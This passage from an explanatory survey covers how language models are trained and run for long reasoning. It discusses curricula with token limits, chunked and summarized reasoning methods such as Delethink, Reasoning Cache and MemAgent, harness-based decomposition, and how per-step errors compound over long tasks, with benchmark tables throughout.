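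Qu and colleagues also tested whether DeepScaleR had needed its 16K stage. They took the model from the end of the 8K stage, extended its thinking to 16K with budget forcing, and compared it with the model after training at 16K. The two models had about the same average shortfall from perfect accuracy over all lengths up to 16K. This is encouraging for short training, but the average includes the early part of the chain, where the 8K model was ahead, so that model could still be less accurate at 16K itself.

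### How *e3* trains a model to search

To get models to use extra tokens without prompting, *e3* trains them to search within a single answer by proposing a solution, checking it and trying again if the check fails.

This works only if the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. The paper explains why with a simplified model that makes one guess after another, each wrong with probability p, and always recognizes a right answer. The chance that all k guesses fail is

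p × p × … × p = p^k.

If each guess has an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one of ten guesses is right 65% of the time, and at least one of twenty is right 88% of the time. But if the model cannot check its guesses, it has no way to pick the right one, and making more of them hardly helps.

The researchers tested this idea with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines a set of numbers into an equation that gives a target value, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. After training with limits of 512 to about 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens. The other task was multiplying five-digit numbers, where checking the result is about as hard as calculating it. There, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the researchers first taught the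 model to check intermediate steps in its multiplications, it extrapolated well on that task too.

### How failed attempts lengthen or shorten a chain

Reinforcement learning can train a model to routinely check its work when it already has the ability to do so. *e3* attributes much of this effect to negative gradients, the part of the update that makes failed attempts less likely. When a model finishes with a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of every token in the attempt, including the token that ends it. Other continuations become more likely, and one of them may be "Wait" followed by another check.

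To test this, the researchers removed the penalties for failed attempts and trained only on the successful ones. On Countdown, responses stopped getting longer and the number of attempts within each response levelled off. On maths problems, more responses ended in repeated text. The model trained with the penalties was also more accurate on hard maths problems, and its lead grew when the researchers doubled the token limit used in testing.

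Penalizing attempts that reach the token limit has the opposite effect. These attempts contain no end marker, so the penalty doesn't discourage stopping, and it makes the long reasoning less likely. Whether penalizing failures lengthens or shortens a model's reasoning therefore depends on how many failed attempts finish within the limit.

Researchers trained models on easy problems with limits of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens. The 4K model was the best of the three when tested at 4K, but it gained nothing between 8K and 32K and tended to stop early with wrong answers. The 16K model had room for longer searches in training, but it did worse than the 8K model when both were tested at 16K. The researchers attribute this to noisier training updates from long attempts.

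Difficulty matters for the same reason, since more attempts at hard problems exceed the limit. With a limit of 8K tokens in both training and testing, a model trained on easy, medium and hard problems solved 58.9% of a similar mixture, compared with 54.3% for a model trained only on easy ones. On AIME 2025 with 32K tokens, the model trained only on easy problems did better. A developer who looked only at results within the training limit would have chosen the model that did worse at 32K.

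### The coupled curriculum and its results

The *e3* curriculum therefore raises difficulty and the token limit together. At each stage, the developer picks the smallest limit B at which doubling the limit would bring the current model only a small improvement on that stage's problems:

accuracy at 2B ≤ 1.2 × accuracy at B

If the model solves 40% of the problems at 8K and 46% at 16K, a limit of 8K is enough, because 46% is below 48% (1.2 × 40%). If it solves 60% at 16K, the limit should be higher than 8K.

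The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, another Alibaba model, on easy problems with an 8K-token limit, then on medium and hard problems with a 16K limit. Their rule also allowed 24K for the second stage, but they chose 16K because GPU memory was limited. They tested the trained model with up to 32K tokens on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, a university-run maths competition for high-school students.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | After *e3* training |
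|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, single attempt | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| AIME 2025, at least one of 32 attempts correct | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| HMMT 2025, single attempt | 22.2% | 24.7% |
| HMMT 2025, at least one of 32 attempts correct | 54.9% | 56.1% |

The trained model's accuracy kept rising between 16K and 32K tokens, so it extrapolated to twice its training limit. It also did better when left to continue on its own than with budget forcing. However, the scores in the table combine gains from training with gains from extra length, so the 8.3-point improvement on AIME is not a measure of extrapolation.

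The starting model also limits what the result can show. The paper notes that developers commonly allow outputs of 32K tokens when training models such as Qwen3, so Qwen3-1.7B had probably already been trained on chains twice as long as any in the *e3* training. The *e3* training may have preserved or improved an existing ability to reason at 32K, which is easier than creating that ability from short episodes.

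### Where the gains level off

In a summary of earlier work, Wu and colleagues estimate that methods based on carefully chosen data and curricula, including *e3*, extrapolate to around three or four times the training limit and then level off. This agrees with the *e3* results after the first stage of training, when the model trained with an 8K-token limit kept improving on AIME 2025 up to 24K tokens and gained less beyond that.

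Repetition seems to be a major reason for the ceiling. *e3* reports that beyond a certain length, its model tended to copy earlier parts of its reasoning, and identifies this as the main obstacle to training on longer outputs. Copied text uses up tokens without adding a new attempt or check.

Countdown appears to exceed the ceiling, with gains at up to 16 times the training limit, but the training limits were so low that this came to only about 8K to 16K tokens. A given model may start repeating itself at a particular length, whatever its training limit was. If so, a high multiple of a very low limit is weak evidence about whether a model trained at 32K tokens could reason for 500K.

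### When short training makes long reasoning worse

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after training, across a wide range of test token limits. They trained the models on DeepScaleR's maths problems, with token limits deliberately set low enough to cut off many attempts. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 before and after training with an 8K limit.

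| Test limit | Before training | After training at 8K |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The trained model extrapolates by Wu and colleagues' definition because it solves more problems at 64K tokens than at 8K. But its accuracy at 64K is 22 points lower than it was before the training, a drop the definition doesn't measure.

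The trained model had mostly stopped using the extra tokens. With a test limit of 64K, its responses averaged about 6,200 tokens over three runs, compared with 27,300 for the original model. All 18 runs on maths, which covered three model families, showed the same gain near the training limit and loss far above it.

The original model ran out of tokens in 95% of its attempts at 8K, so some of the gain at short lengths came from learning to finish. To test whether the loss at long lengths came only from stopping early, Zavidnyi and colleagues appended "Wait" up to four times to the responses of a version trained at 4K. Its accuracy on AIME at 64K did not change. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning as well as teaching it to stop. But the intervention added fewer than 3,000 tokens per response, so the chains were still far shorter than the original model's. The model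 might recover some accuracy if it reasoned for 27,000 tokens.

The damage was smaller when fewer attempts hit the limit. Training at 8K on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that need much less reasoning, raised accuracy at 8K by 11.6 points and lowered it at 64K by 6.8. Models trained to imitate written solutions, without reinforcement learning, also showed the loss when the solutions had been artificially cut short, but not when they were naturally short. This fits the observation in *e3* that the distilled model, which had learned from R1's solutions, extrapolated about as well as models tuned with reinforcement learning.

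Zavidnyi and colleagues tried several remedies for the accuracy loss at 64K. A penalty that increased gradually over the last 512 tokens made the loss worse. Forcing the model to answer when an attempt was cut off during training largely prevented the loss, but it also removed most of the gain at 8K. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved more accuracy at long lengths but lost some at short ones. None of the changes kept both the full gain at 8K and the original accuracy at 64K.

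These results are compatible with *e3*, whose rule would have excluded such low limits. The rule allows doubling the limit to multiply accuracy by at most 1.2. On AIME, going from 8K to 16K multiplied the original Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 3.7, and going from 32K to 64K multiplied it by slightly more than 1.2. The rule applies to the training problems, which may be easier than AIME, so the appropriate limit could be lower than these figures suggest. Still, a model that already benefits from long reasoning seems to need a fairly high training limit just to keep that ability.

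The loss was much smaller on other kinds of task. After training at 8K on maths, Qwen3.5-4B scored 2.2 points lower than the original model on GPQA Diamond at 64K and 1.0 point lower on LiveCodeBench, where its average response length fell from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that the original model often reasoned for longer than these tasks required.

A low training limit can also reduce accuracy on unfamiliar problems that do not need a long chain of reasoning. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on maths at different token limits and gave each model ten attempts at every test problem. On problems similar to those in training, raising the limit above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement. On less familiar problems, accuracy kept rising with the training limit, even when every model had the same 4,096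 tokens in the test. The models had evidently learned something from longer episodes that carried over to new problems, which testing only on familiar problems would not have shown.

However, developers cannot keep raising the training limit, because training on longer responses takes more compute. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, accuracy kept improving as responses got longer. But when responses averaged about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took around four hours on 256 A100 GPUs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. Four such steps would use more than the 3,800 GPU-hours of DeepScaleR's entire training. In standard attention, the part of the network that relates each token to all the earlier ones, compute grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length of responses requires about four times as much compute for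 that part.

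## Splitting long reasoning into short segments

As a model reasons, its context keeps growing, which makes the compute for attention grow quadratically and causes unbroken chains of reasoning to fail past their training limit. A developer can prevent this by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens, deleting most of what it wrote, and letting it continue from a short piece of the earlier text. Each segment then stays about as short as those in training, and longer problems just take more segments. This is partly why such a system generalizes to long problems.

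The model still has to leave enough information for the next segment, and use what it finds there.

### Delethink

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this, called Delethink. In mathematics, a process is "Markovian" if its next step depends only on its present state.

The model reads the question and writes up to 8K tokens. If it hasn't finished, a program clears the context and builds a new prompt from the question and the last 4K tokens. It also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. The model then writes up to 4K more tokens, which fills the 8K window again, and the program repeats the procedure. With at most five chunks, the total comes to

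8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens.

Nobody tells the model what to put in the last 4K tokens of a chunk. The program scores only the final answer, and the tokens in every chunk receive the same GRPO advantage. If a chunk happens to end with a restatement of progress that helps later chunks reach the right answer, the update makes such restatements more likely.

We can compare how much computation attention needs by counting the pairs of tokens it processes. An unbroken chain of N tokens has about N²/2 pairs, so 24,000 tokens have 288 million. Delethink's first chunk has 8,000²/2, or 32 million. Each later chunk adds another 32 million because it also fills an 8,000-token window, half of it with carried-over text. Five chunks therefore produce the same 24,000 tokens with 160 million pairs. The table extends this calculation, leaving out the short question.

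| Total tokens | Pairs in one chain (millions) | Chunks | Pairs in chunks (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 24,000 | 288 | 5 | 160 | 1.8 |
| 96,000 | 4,608 | 23 | 736 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 249 | 7,968 | 63 |

With chunks, doubling the total length only doubles the attention cost.

The overall saving is smaller because attention is only one part of the network. Compute for the other parts grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and Delethink processes the carried-over tokens twice. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that total compute falls 17-fold at one million tokens. Below about 32K tokens, Delethink can be slower than an unbroken chain. They estimate that training with an average of about 96K tokens per attempt would take one H100, a newer chip than the A100, 7 months with Delethink and 27 months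 with unbroken chains.

### Delethink beyond its training length

The researchers used Delethink to train the distilled model that DeepScaleR had started from, for 1,000 steps on the same maths problems that DeepScaleR used. They trained a second copy with unbroken chains of up to 24K tokens. The Delethink model scored higher than this copy on three sets of competition problems and about the same or slightly higher on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A third copy, trained with unbroken chains of up to 8K tokens, scored about five points lower than the Delethink model, so the additional chunks helped.

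When the researchers raised the limit in testing, the models with unbroken chains levelled off near their training limits. Delethink kept improving up to 128K tokens, which took 31 chunks instead of the five it had in training. It needed as many as 140K tokens to solve some AIME 2025 problems.

However, much of this ability existed before training. The original distilled model was about as accurate with 8K chunks as with an unbroken chain. On both AIME tests, its accuracy with chunks also kept improving past around 32K tokens, where accuracy with an unbroken chain levelled off. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model working in chunks is less likely to stop because its context doesn't show how long it has been reasoning and appears to have plenty of room left. Deleting old text may also help by removing passages that the model would otherwise copy.

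Training on more chunks may improve accuracy further. The team trained the Delethink model for another 150 steps with up to 23 chunks, or 96K tokens. Its accuracy on AIME matched or exceeded the earlier model's accuracy with 128K tokens. The new training problems were also harder, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Reason, summarize, discard, repeat

Delethink carries over whatever the model wrote last, even if its most useful result came 10,000 tokens earlier. Wu and colleagues' Reasoning Cache instead has the model write a summary for the next segment.

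In each turn, the model reasons for up to 16K tokens. It then uses this reasoning and the previous summary to write an updated summary of at most 2,048 tokens, usually one or two paragraphs. The program discards the reasoning, and the next turn starts from the question and the new summary. The model gives its answer in the last turn.

In one problem, the model had to find the smallest sum of distinct squares that together contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In its first turn, it tried many combinations and settled on 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784. It listed these squares in its summary and wrote that no other combination had worked. It began the next turn by checking their digits one by one. The model most often used summaries for this kind of checking, although it also often tried a different strategy.

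Wu and colleagues argue that the method works because many models are better at summarizing an attempt and improving on the summary than at solving the problem from scratch. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 57% on the November 2025 HMMT when given summaries, compared with 47% or 50%, depending on the instructions, when given its whole previous attempt. Accuracy was highest with summaries of two paragraphs or more and lower with very short ones.

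The segments also need to be long enough for the model to make progress. Halving the reasoning limit to 8K tokens made little difference, although it cut off about a fifth of attempts. A 4K limit cut off nearly half, and accuracy fell substantially. The summaries then recorded so little progress that the model tended to start again.

### Training on stored summaries

Wu and colleagues score each attempt separately. Running a dozen turns and scoring only the last answer would have meant training on long episodes again. For each problem, the model runs three turns, and the program picks two of the three resulting summaries. The model then makes eight new attempts from each chosen summary, with a limit of 16K tokens, and an attempt earns a reward if its own answer is right. GRPO then compares attempts that started from the same summary.

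This would teach the model to use only early summaries, and later ones may look quite different. The researchers therefore store the summaries. The next time a problem comes up, the model starts from a stored summary, runs three more turns and saves the results. Each pass through the training problems takes the model three turns further, without generating the whole sequence at once.

Training with stored summaries helped most at long lengths. The second stage of training, which introduced the summaries, raised accuracy on AIME 2025 over the first stage by 2.7 points at 16K tokens and 9.4 points at 192K. Without the summaries, the second stage gained about 4 points at 192K.

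Reasoning Cache uses much less attention compute than training on unbroken attempts. If a 16K-token attempt takes one unit of attention compute, eight unbroken attempts at 192K, each 12 times as long, would take 8 × 12² = 1,152 units. Reasoning Cache would take about 19 units, from three turns that produce summaries and 16 scored attempts. At 512K tokens, the unbroken attempts would take 8,192 units, while a Reasoning Cache training step would still take about 19.

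### How much of the gain comes from training

The trained model, RCT-4B, reached nearly 70% on HMMT with about 512K tokens, up from 40% at 16K. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of rewritten olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 41% at 16K to 58% at 256K. Both starting figures match the untrained model's scores, so the increases appear to combine the effects of training and extra turns.

Comparing several 4-billion-parameter models helps to separate them. With Reasoning Cache, the models had 192K tokens on HMMT and 256K on the other two tests. FrontierScience contains problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

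| Model and method | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one chain of 16K | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning, one chain of 32K | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one chain of 81K | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |
| Untrained model with Reasoning Cache | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning, with Reasoning Cache | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
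| RCT-4B with Reasoning Cache | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |

On HMMT, the procedure alone added about 17 points to the untrained model's score, and training added another 10. On IMO-AnswerBench, training added more than the procedure. Some of the gain from training came from general improvement at maths, since a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also did better once it used summaries. Training specifically for Reasoning Cache added 5 or 6 points more than ordinary training on the two maths tests, and less than one point more on the science test.

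The method can also solve problems that repeated sampling does not. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in 256 independent attempts. With 16 tries of up to 256K tokens each, RCT-4B solved nearly 35% of them at least once, compared with 20% for the untrained model using the same procedure.

The increase beyond training was smaller than the 32-fold increase from 16K to 512K total tokens. Even in the first stage, a scored attempt could follow three earlier turns, for up to 64K tokens of reasoning in total, and stored summaries later extended this further. No single context was much longer than 16K, either in training or in use.

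### Reading millions of tokens through a small window

A task can also be long because there is a lot to read. MemAgent (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about documents by reading them piece by piece and keeping notes. After each piece, the model replaces its old notes with new ones, and at the end it answers from the notes alone.

The model works within a window of 8,192 tokens. Of these, up to 1,024 are for the question, up to 5,000 for the current piece of the document, up to 1,024 for the existing notes and up to 1,024 for the model's output. The remaining 120 are for fixed formatting. During training, the only reward is for a correct final answer, and the update applies that reward to every round of note-taking that led to the answer.

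Yu and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on documents of about 60,000 tokens (12 pieces) and tested them on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens (700 pieces).

| Document length | MemAgent, 7 billion | MemAgent, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-1M, whole document at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7K | 81.3% | 80.5% | 61.7% |
| 112K | 79.7% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| 896K | 74.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
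| 3.5M | 71.9% | 71.1% | not tested |

The comparison model has a nominal context window of a million tokens but answered nothing correctly at 896K, which shows that fitting a task within the window doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Training mattered more here than it did for Delethink. Without reinforcement learning, the note-taking procedure still beat reading the whole document at once, but its accuracy dropped substantially as documents got longer. These models seem to have largely lacked the skill of deciding what to keep from a page before seeing the remaining pages.

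The test also favours short notes because each document consists of a few relevant passages and many distractors, so a longer document mostly adds text to ignore. Accuracy held up when the researchers made the notes harder to keep by placing one group of relevant passages at the beginning and the other at the end. But a question that needed hundreds of separate facts could require more than 1,024 tokens of notes at any document length.

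### Folding and compacting an agent's history

An agent can use context folding to keep its context from filling up. It opens a separate branch for a subtask, such as finding out why a test fails. When the agent finishes the subtask, the program removes the branch's steps from the main context and keeps a short summary of the result. If the agent spends 50 turns on the failing test, only a few sentences about it remain in the main context.

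Many coding agents do something similar through compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary when the context window fills up. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes compaction and calls to sub-agents as tools found in most modern coding agents. Developers can add compaction to a model that wasn't trained to use it, so a product's use of compaction doesn't show that the model learned to write good summaries.

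Learning to write good summaries from an outcome reward is difficult because summary tokens receive little of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model. FoldAct, a method for training agents that fold their context, addresses this problem. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens in each of 20 turns and then a 200-token summary. If every token has equal weight in the update, the summary accounts for only about 2% of it, although everything the agent does next depends on those 200 tokens. MemAgent largely avoids this problem because nearly everything it writes is notes.

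Rewarding summaries directly is also difficult. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary according to how many of the attempts that followed it were correct. A model trained only on this reward did no better than the untrained model, and adding the reward to the usual training made the results worse. They suspect the reward was misleading because even an excellent summary scores zero if the problem is too hard to finish in the next turn. The final version of Reasoning Cache therefore trains the model to use summaries but doesn't directly train it to write them.

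### Harnesses that make each call look familiar

A harness is the program that decides what a model sees in each call and what happens to its output. In a July 2026 post, Zhang and Khattab argued that the harness can itself be a source of generalization. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, summarizes their argument as the claim that a good harness can make an unfamiliar task look familiar. Zhang and his co-authors later developed this into the idea of a "locally in-distribution" task, in which every call gives the model a prompt it can handle well, even if the whole task is new.

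They focused on the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that keeps a long text outside the context window and lets the model handle it by writing code. For example, to count how many of 1,000 questions ask about a place, the model might write a loop that sends 20 questions at a time to a fresh language model call and adds up the answers. If there are 8,000 questions, the same code works and makes more calls, each as short as before.

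To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had 32K to 64K tokens and two hidden items to find, while the test texts had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight hidden items. With the RLM harness, they trained only the top-level calls, which write the code.

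A model that read the text directly often earned higher rewards in training than one with a harness, but its results on long texts lagged behind its training rewards. The RLM learned more slowly, but its rewards on long texts stayed close to those on short ones. A simpler harness, which let the model write code but not call other models, also did well on tasks that code alone could solve, but it struggled on tasks that required reading and judging the pieces of text.

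Short calls alone were not enough. With Pi, a coding-agent harness that can use sub-agents, the model sometimes read a fixed part of the data or wrote out long lists by hand. These strategies earned rewards on short texts but failed on long ones. The model has to learn a procedure that doesn't depend on length, but training on short texts doesn't always reward such a procedure over a shortcut.

### Where the harness advantage ends

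The advantage largely depended on the long task having the same structure as the short one. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on eight harder benchmarks that required dividing the work differently. Training on the short tasks raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average with the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, but the untrained model scored 22.6 without any harness. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 46.1 to 48.5 and got somewhat worse on three benchmarks.

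The researchers achieved a larger gain by teaching the model a strategy for each kind of task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 analyzed examples from each benchmark, separate from the test questions, and proposed a program for dividing up the work. It then built artificial tasks that the program could solve. After learning to imitate solutions to these tasks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 58.5 and needed about a third as many turns. For some benchmarks, the researchers replaced the calls to other models with ready-made answers, so the top-level model could be trained to organize a long task without the expense of running it. This could make training much cheaper, but someone must first work out the right strategy for each kind of task.

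Another of their experiments shows how much a fresh context can help. They chose tasks that the resulting model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time, and chained them in groups of four so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the four successes were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains. It completed 55% when it tried to work through all four tasks in the same context, and 78% after further training to hand the remaining tasks to a new copy of the harness. Suggesting this approach in the prompt instead of training the model to do it lowered the result to 47%, so the model had to learn how to delegate.

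A learned strategy could also do harm if the model applies it to tasks where it is wrong. For example, a model that has learned to add up partial counts might do so when asked for the largest one. Hurley tested a small trained model for this and found that it never combined results the wrong way more often than the original model did. One accuracy result seemed to show harm, but the size of the effect changed with the random seed, so the test is inconclusive.

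### When the state does not fit

Every method that discards text assumes that a small part of it is enough to continue. This is often true in maths, where pages of algebra may lead to one equation and the next step needs only that equation. Wu and colleagues expect Reasoning Cache to do worse on problems that require a long search, where the model has to keep track of the options it has tried. If each option takes five tokens to record, a summary of 2,048 tokens has room for about 400. After that, the model has to leave some out and may try them again.

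Crosswords test this limit because the solver must keep track of the grid and all the words found so far. Aghajohari and colleagues gave them to two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, without Delethink training. The models did about as well reasoning in chunks as in an unbroken chain on 7 × 7 puzzles, but worse in chunks on 14 × 14 puzzles, where they still solved part of the task. Training might have taught them to copy the grid into the carried-over text, but this would work only if the grid fit there.

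Larger chunks can help. With 16K chunks, the same two models recovered most of the accuracy of an unbroken chain on maths and science questions, while with 8K chunks they did worse. But if the developer has to lengthen the chunks in proportion to the task, attention compute again grows quadratically with task length.

Reasoning Cache's reward scheme also limits the plans a model can learn. Each turn earns a reward only for its own answer, so a turn spent ruling out approaches or proving a minor result earns nothing, even if it makes the solution possible three turns later. Wu and colleagues expect this to matter most on very hard problems. Rewarding such a turn would require running the later turns and tracing their success back to it, which would bring back some of the computation that short episodes avoid.

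## How errors accumulate as a problem gets longer

More thinking and better summaries give a model more room to work, but many long problems also have more steps that the model must get right. Simple arithmetic predicts how quickly success should fall as steps are added. In practice, success falls faster than predicted in some cases and more slowly in others, and the reasons affect whether training on short problems is enough.

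### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing H steps is

p × p × … × p = p^H.

To find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s, set p^H equal to s and take the logarithm of both sides, which gives

H = ln s / ln p.

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

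| Per-step accuracy | Length completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

If a model gets each step right with the same independent probability p, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The two lengths are ln 0.8 / ln p and ln 0.5 / ln p, so their ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 for any p.

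*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula. It implies that a model whose per-step accuracy improves from 99% to 99.9% can complete tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task by the time it would take a person instead of the number of steps. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of that time. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

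The formula also suggests a limit on what short training episodes can teach. Suppose the training problems have ten steps and GRPO compares 16 attempts at each. At 99% accuracy per step, all 16 attempts succeed on about 20% of the problems. At 99.9%, all 16 succeed on about 85% of them, so those problems provide no training signal. Training has then nearly stopped correcting the model's rare mistakes, yet the model would still fail half of all 693-step tasks. The model will do better on long tasks only if it has learned a more reliable procedure than the short problems required.

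### When the failure rate is not constant

A model that repairs its mistakes can succeed much more often than p^H. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 693. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and returns to the clean state. Such recovery seems uncommon. The paper cites a collection of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

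Per-step accuracy can also fall during a task, because the context gets longer or because earlier mistakes affect later steps. If it drops from 99% to 98% after the thirtieth step, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success falls from 69 steps to about 49.

It is hard to tell from success rates whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that METR's 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so success declines more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's parameter k equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower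 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has a per-step accuracy of 99.9% on half of the tasks and 95% on the other half. It would complete 46% of 100-step tasks and 41% of 200-step tasks. If every step had the same error rate on all tasks, completion would fall from 46% to 21%. The failure rate per step seems to decline with length only because the model has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by step 100.

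In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, and proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If succeeding twice at the shorter task is more likely, something gets worse with length.

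In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign that the failure rate declined for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising failure rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. His method also assumes that repeated runs fail independently and that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one. Long tasks might be harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture. To settle this, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths, which is easiest with artificial tasks.

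### Measuring execution alone

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that can be extended indefinitely without requiring the model to plan or know anything. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple", worth 12, and "chair", worth −30, the correct answers are 12 and then −18. Because the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), any failure is in carrying out the plan, which they call execution.

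The first tests used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered without thinking. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its success rate would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models got through more turns without a mistake, even though the smaller ones already did single steps well. The models were nearly perfect at looking up values or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, but had difficulty keeping a running total while doing both.

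Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with an artificial history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which shows that context length affects accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors.

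Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just old mistakes carried forward. The researchers attribute the effect to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

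Self-conditioning doesn't change the number of steps a model completes without any mistake, because that count stops at the first mistake. It matters more in tasks where mistakes can be repaired, since each error makes recovery less likely. It may well affect agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, for example an agent repeating a search that had already failed. These labels depend on judgement, and a hard task could cause both the early errors and the later ones.

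### Why thinking helps

With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever text came before. The models also discard their thinking after each turn, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers in the next turn.

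Deleting older turns from the context also helped models that didn't think last longer, which gives some independent support for the benefit of a fresh start. This works because the task needs only the running total. Delethink relies on the same condition to discard most of a chain of thought. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less effective. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

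Thinking also lets a model carry out more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model could handle more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. *Think Fast* (2026) found a similar limit in newer models. The best could reliably follow only five or six linked facts without writing anything down. Thinking models did far better. The last column of the table shows their error rates, calculated from their results with the compounding formula.

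| Thinking model | Steps completed at 80% accuracy | Implied steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 9,750 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 540 |

These error rates are rough, because a model can correct itself while thinking and a network can add several numbers in parallel. Multiplying a chain of small matrices is harder to do in parallel, and on that task too, the models could do very little without a chain of thought and much more with one.

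### Mistakes that persist

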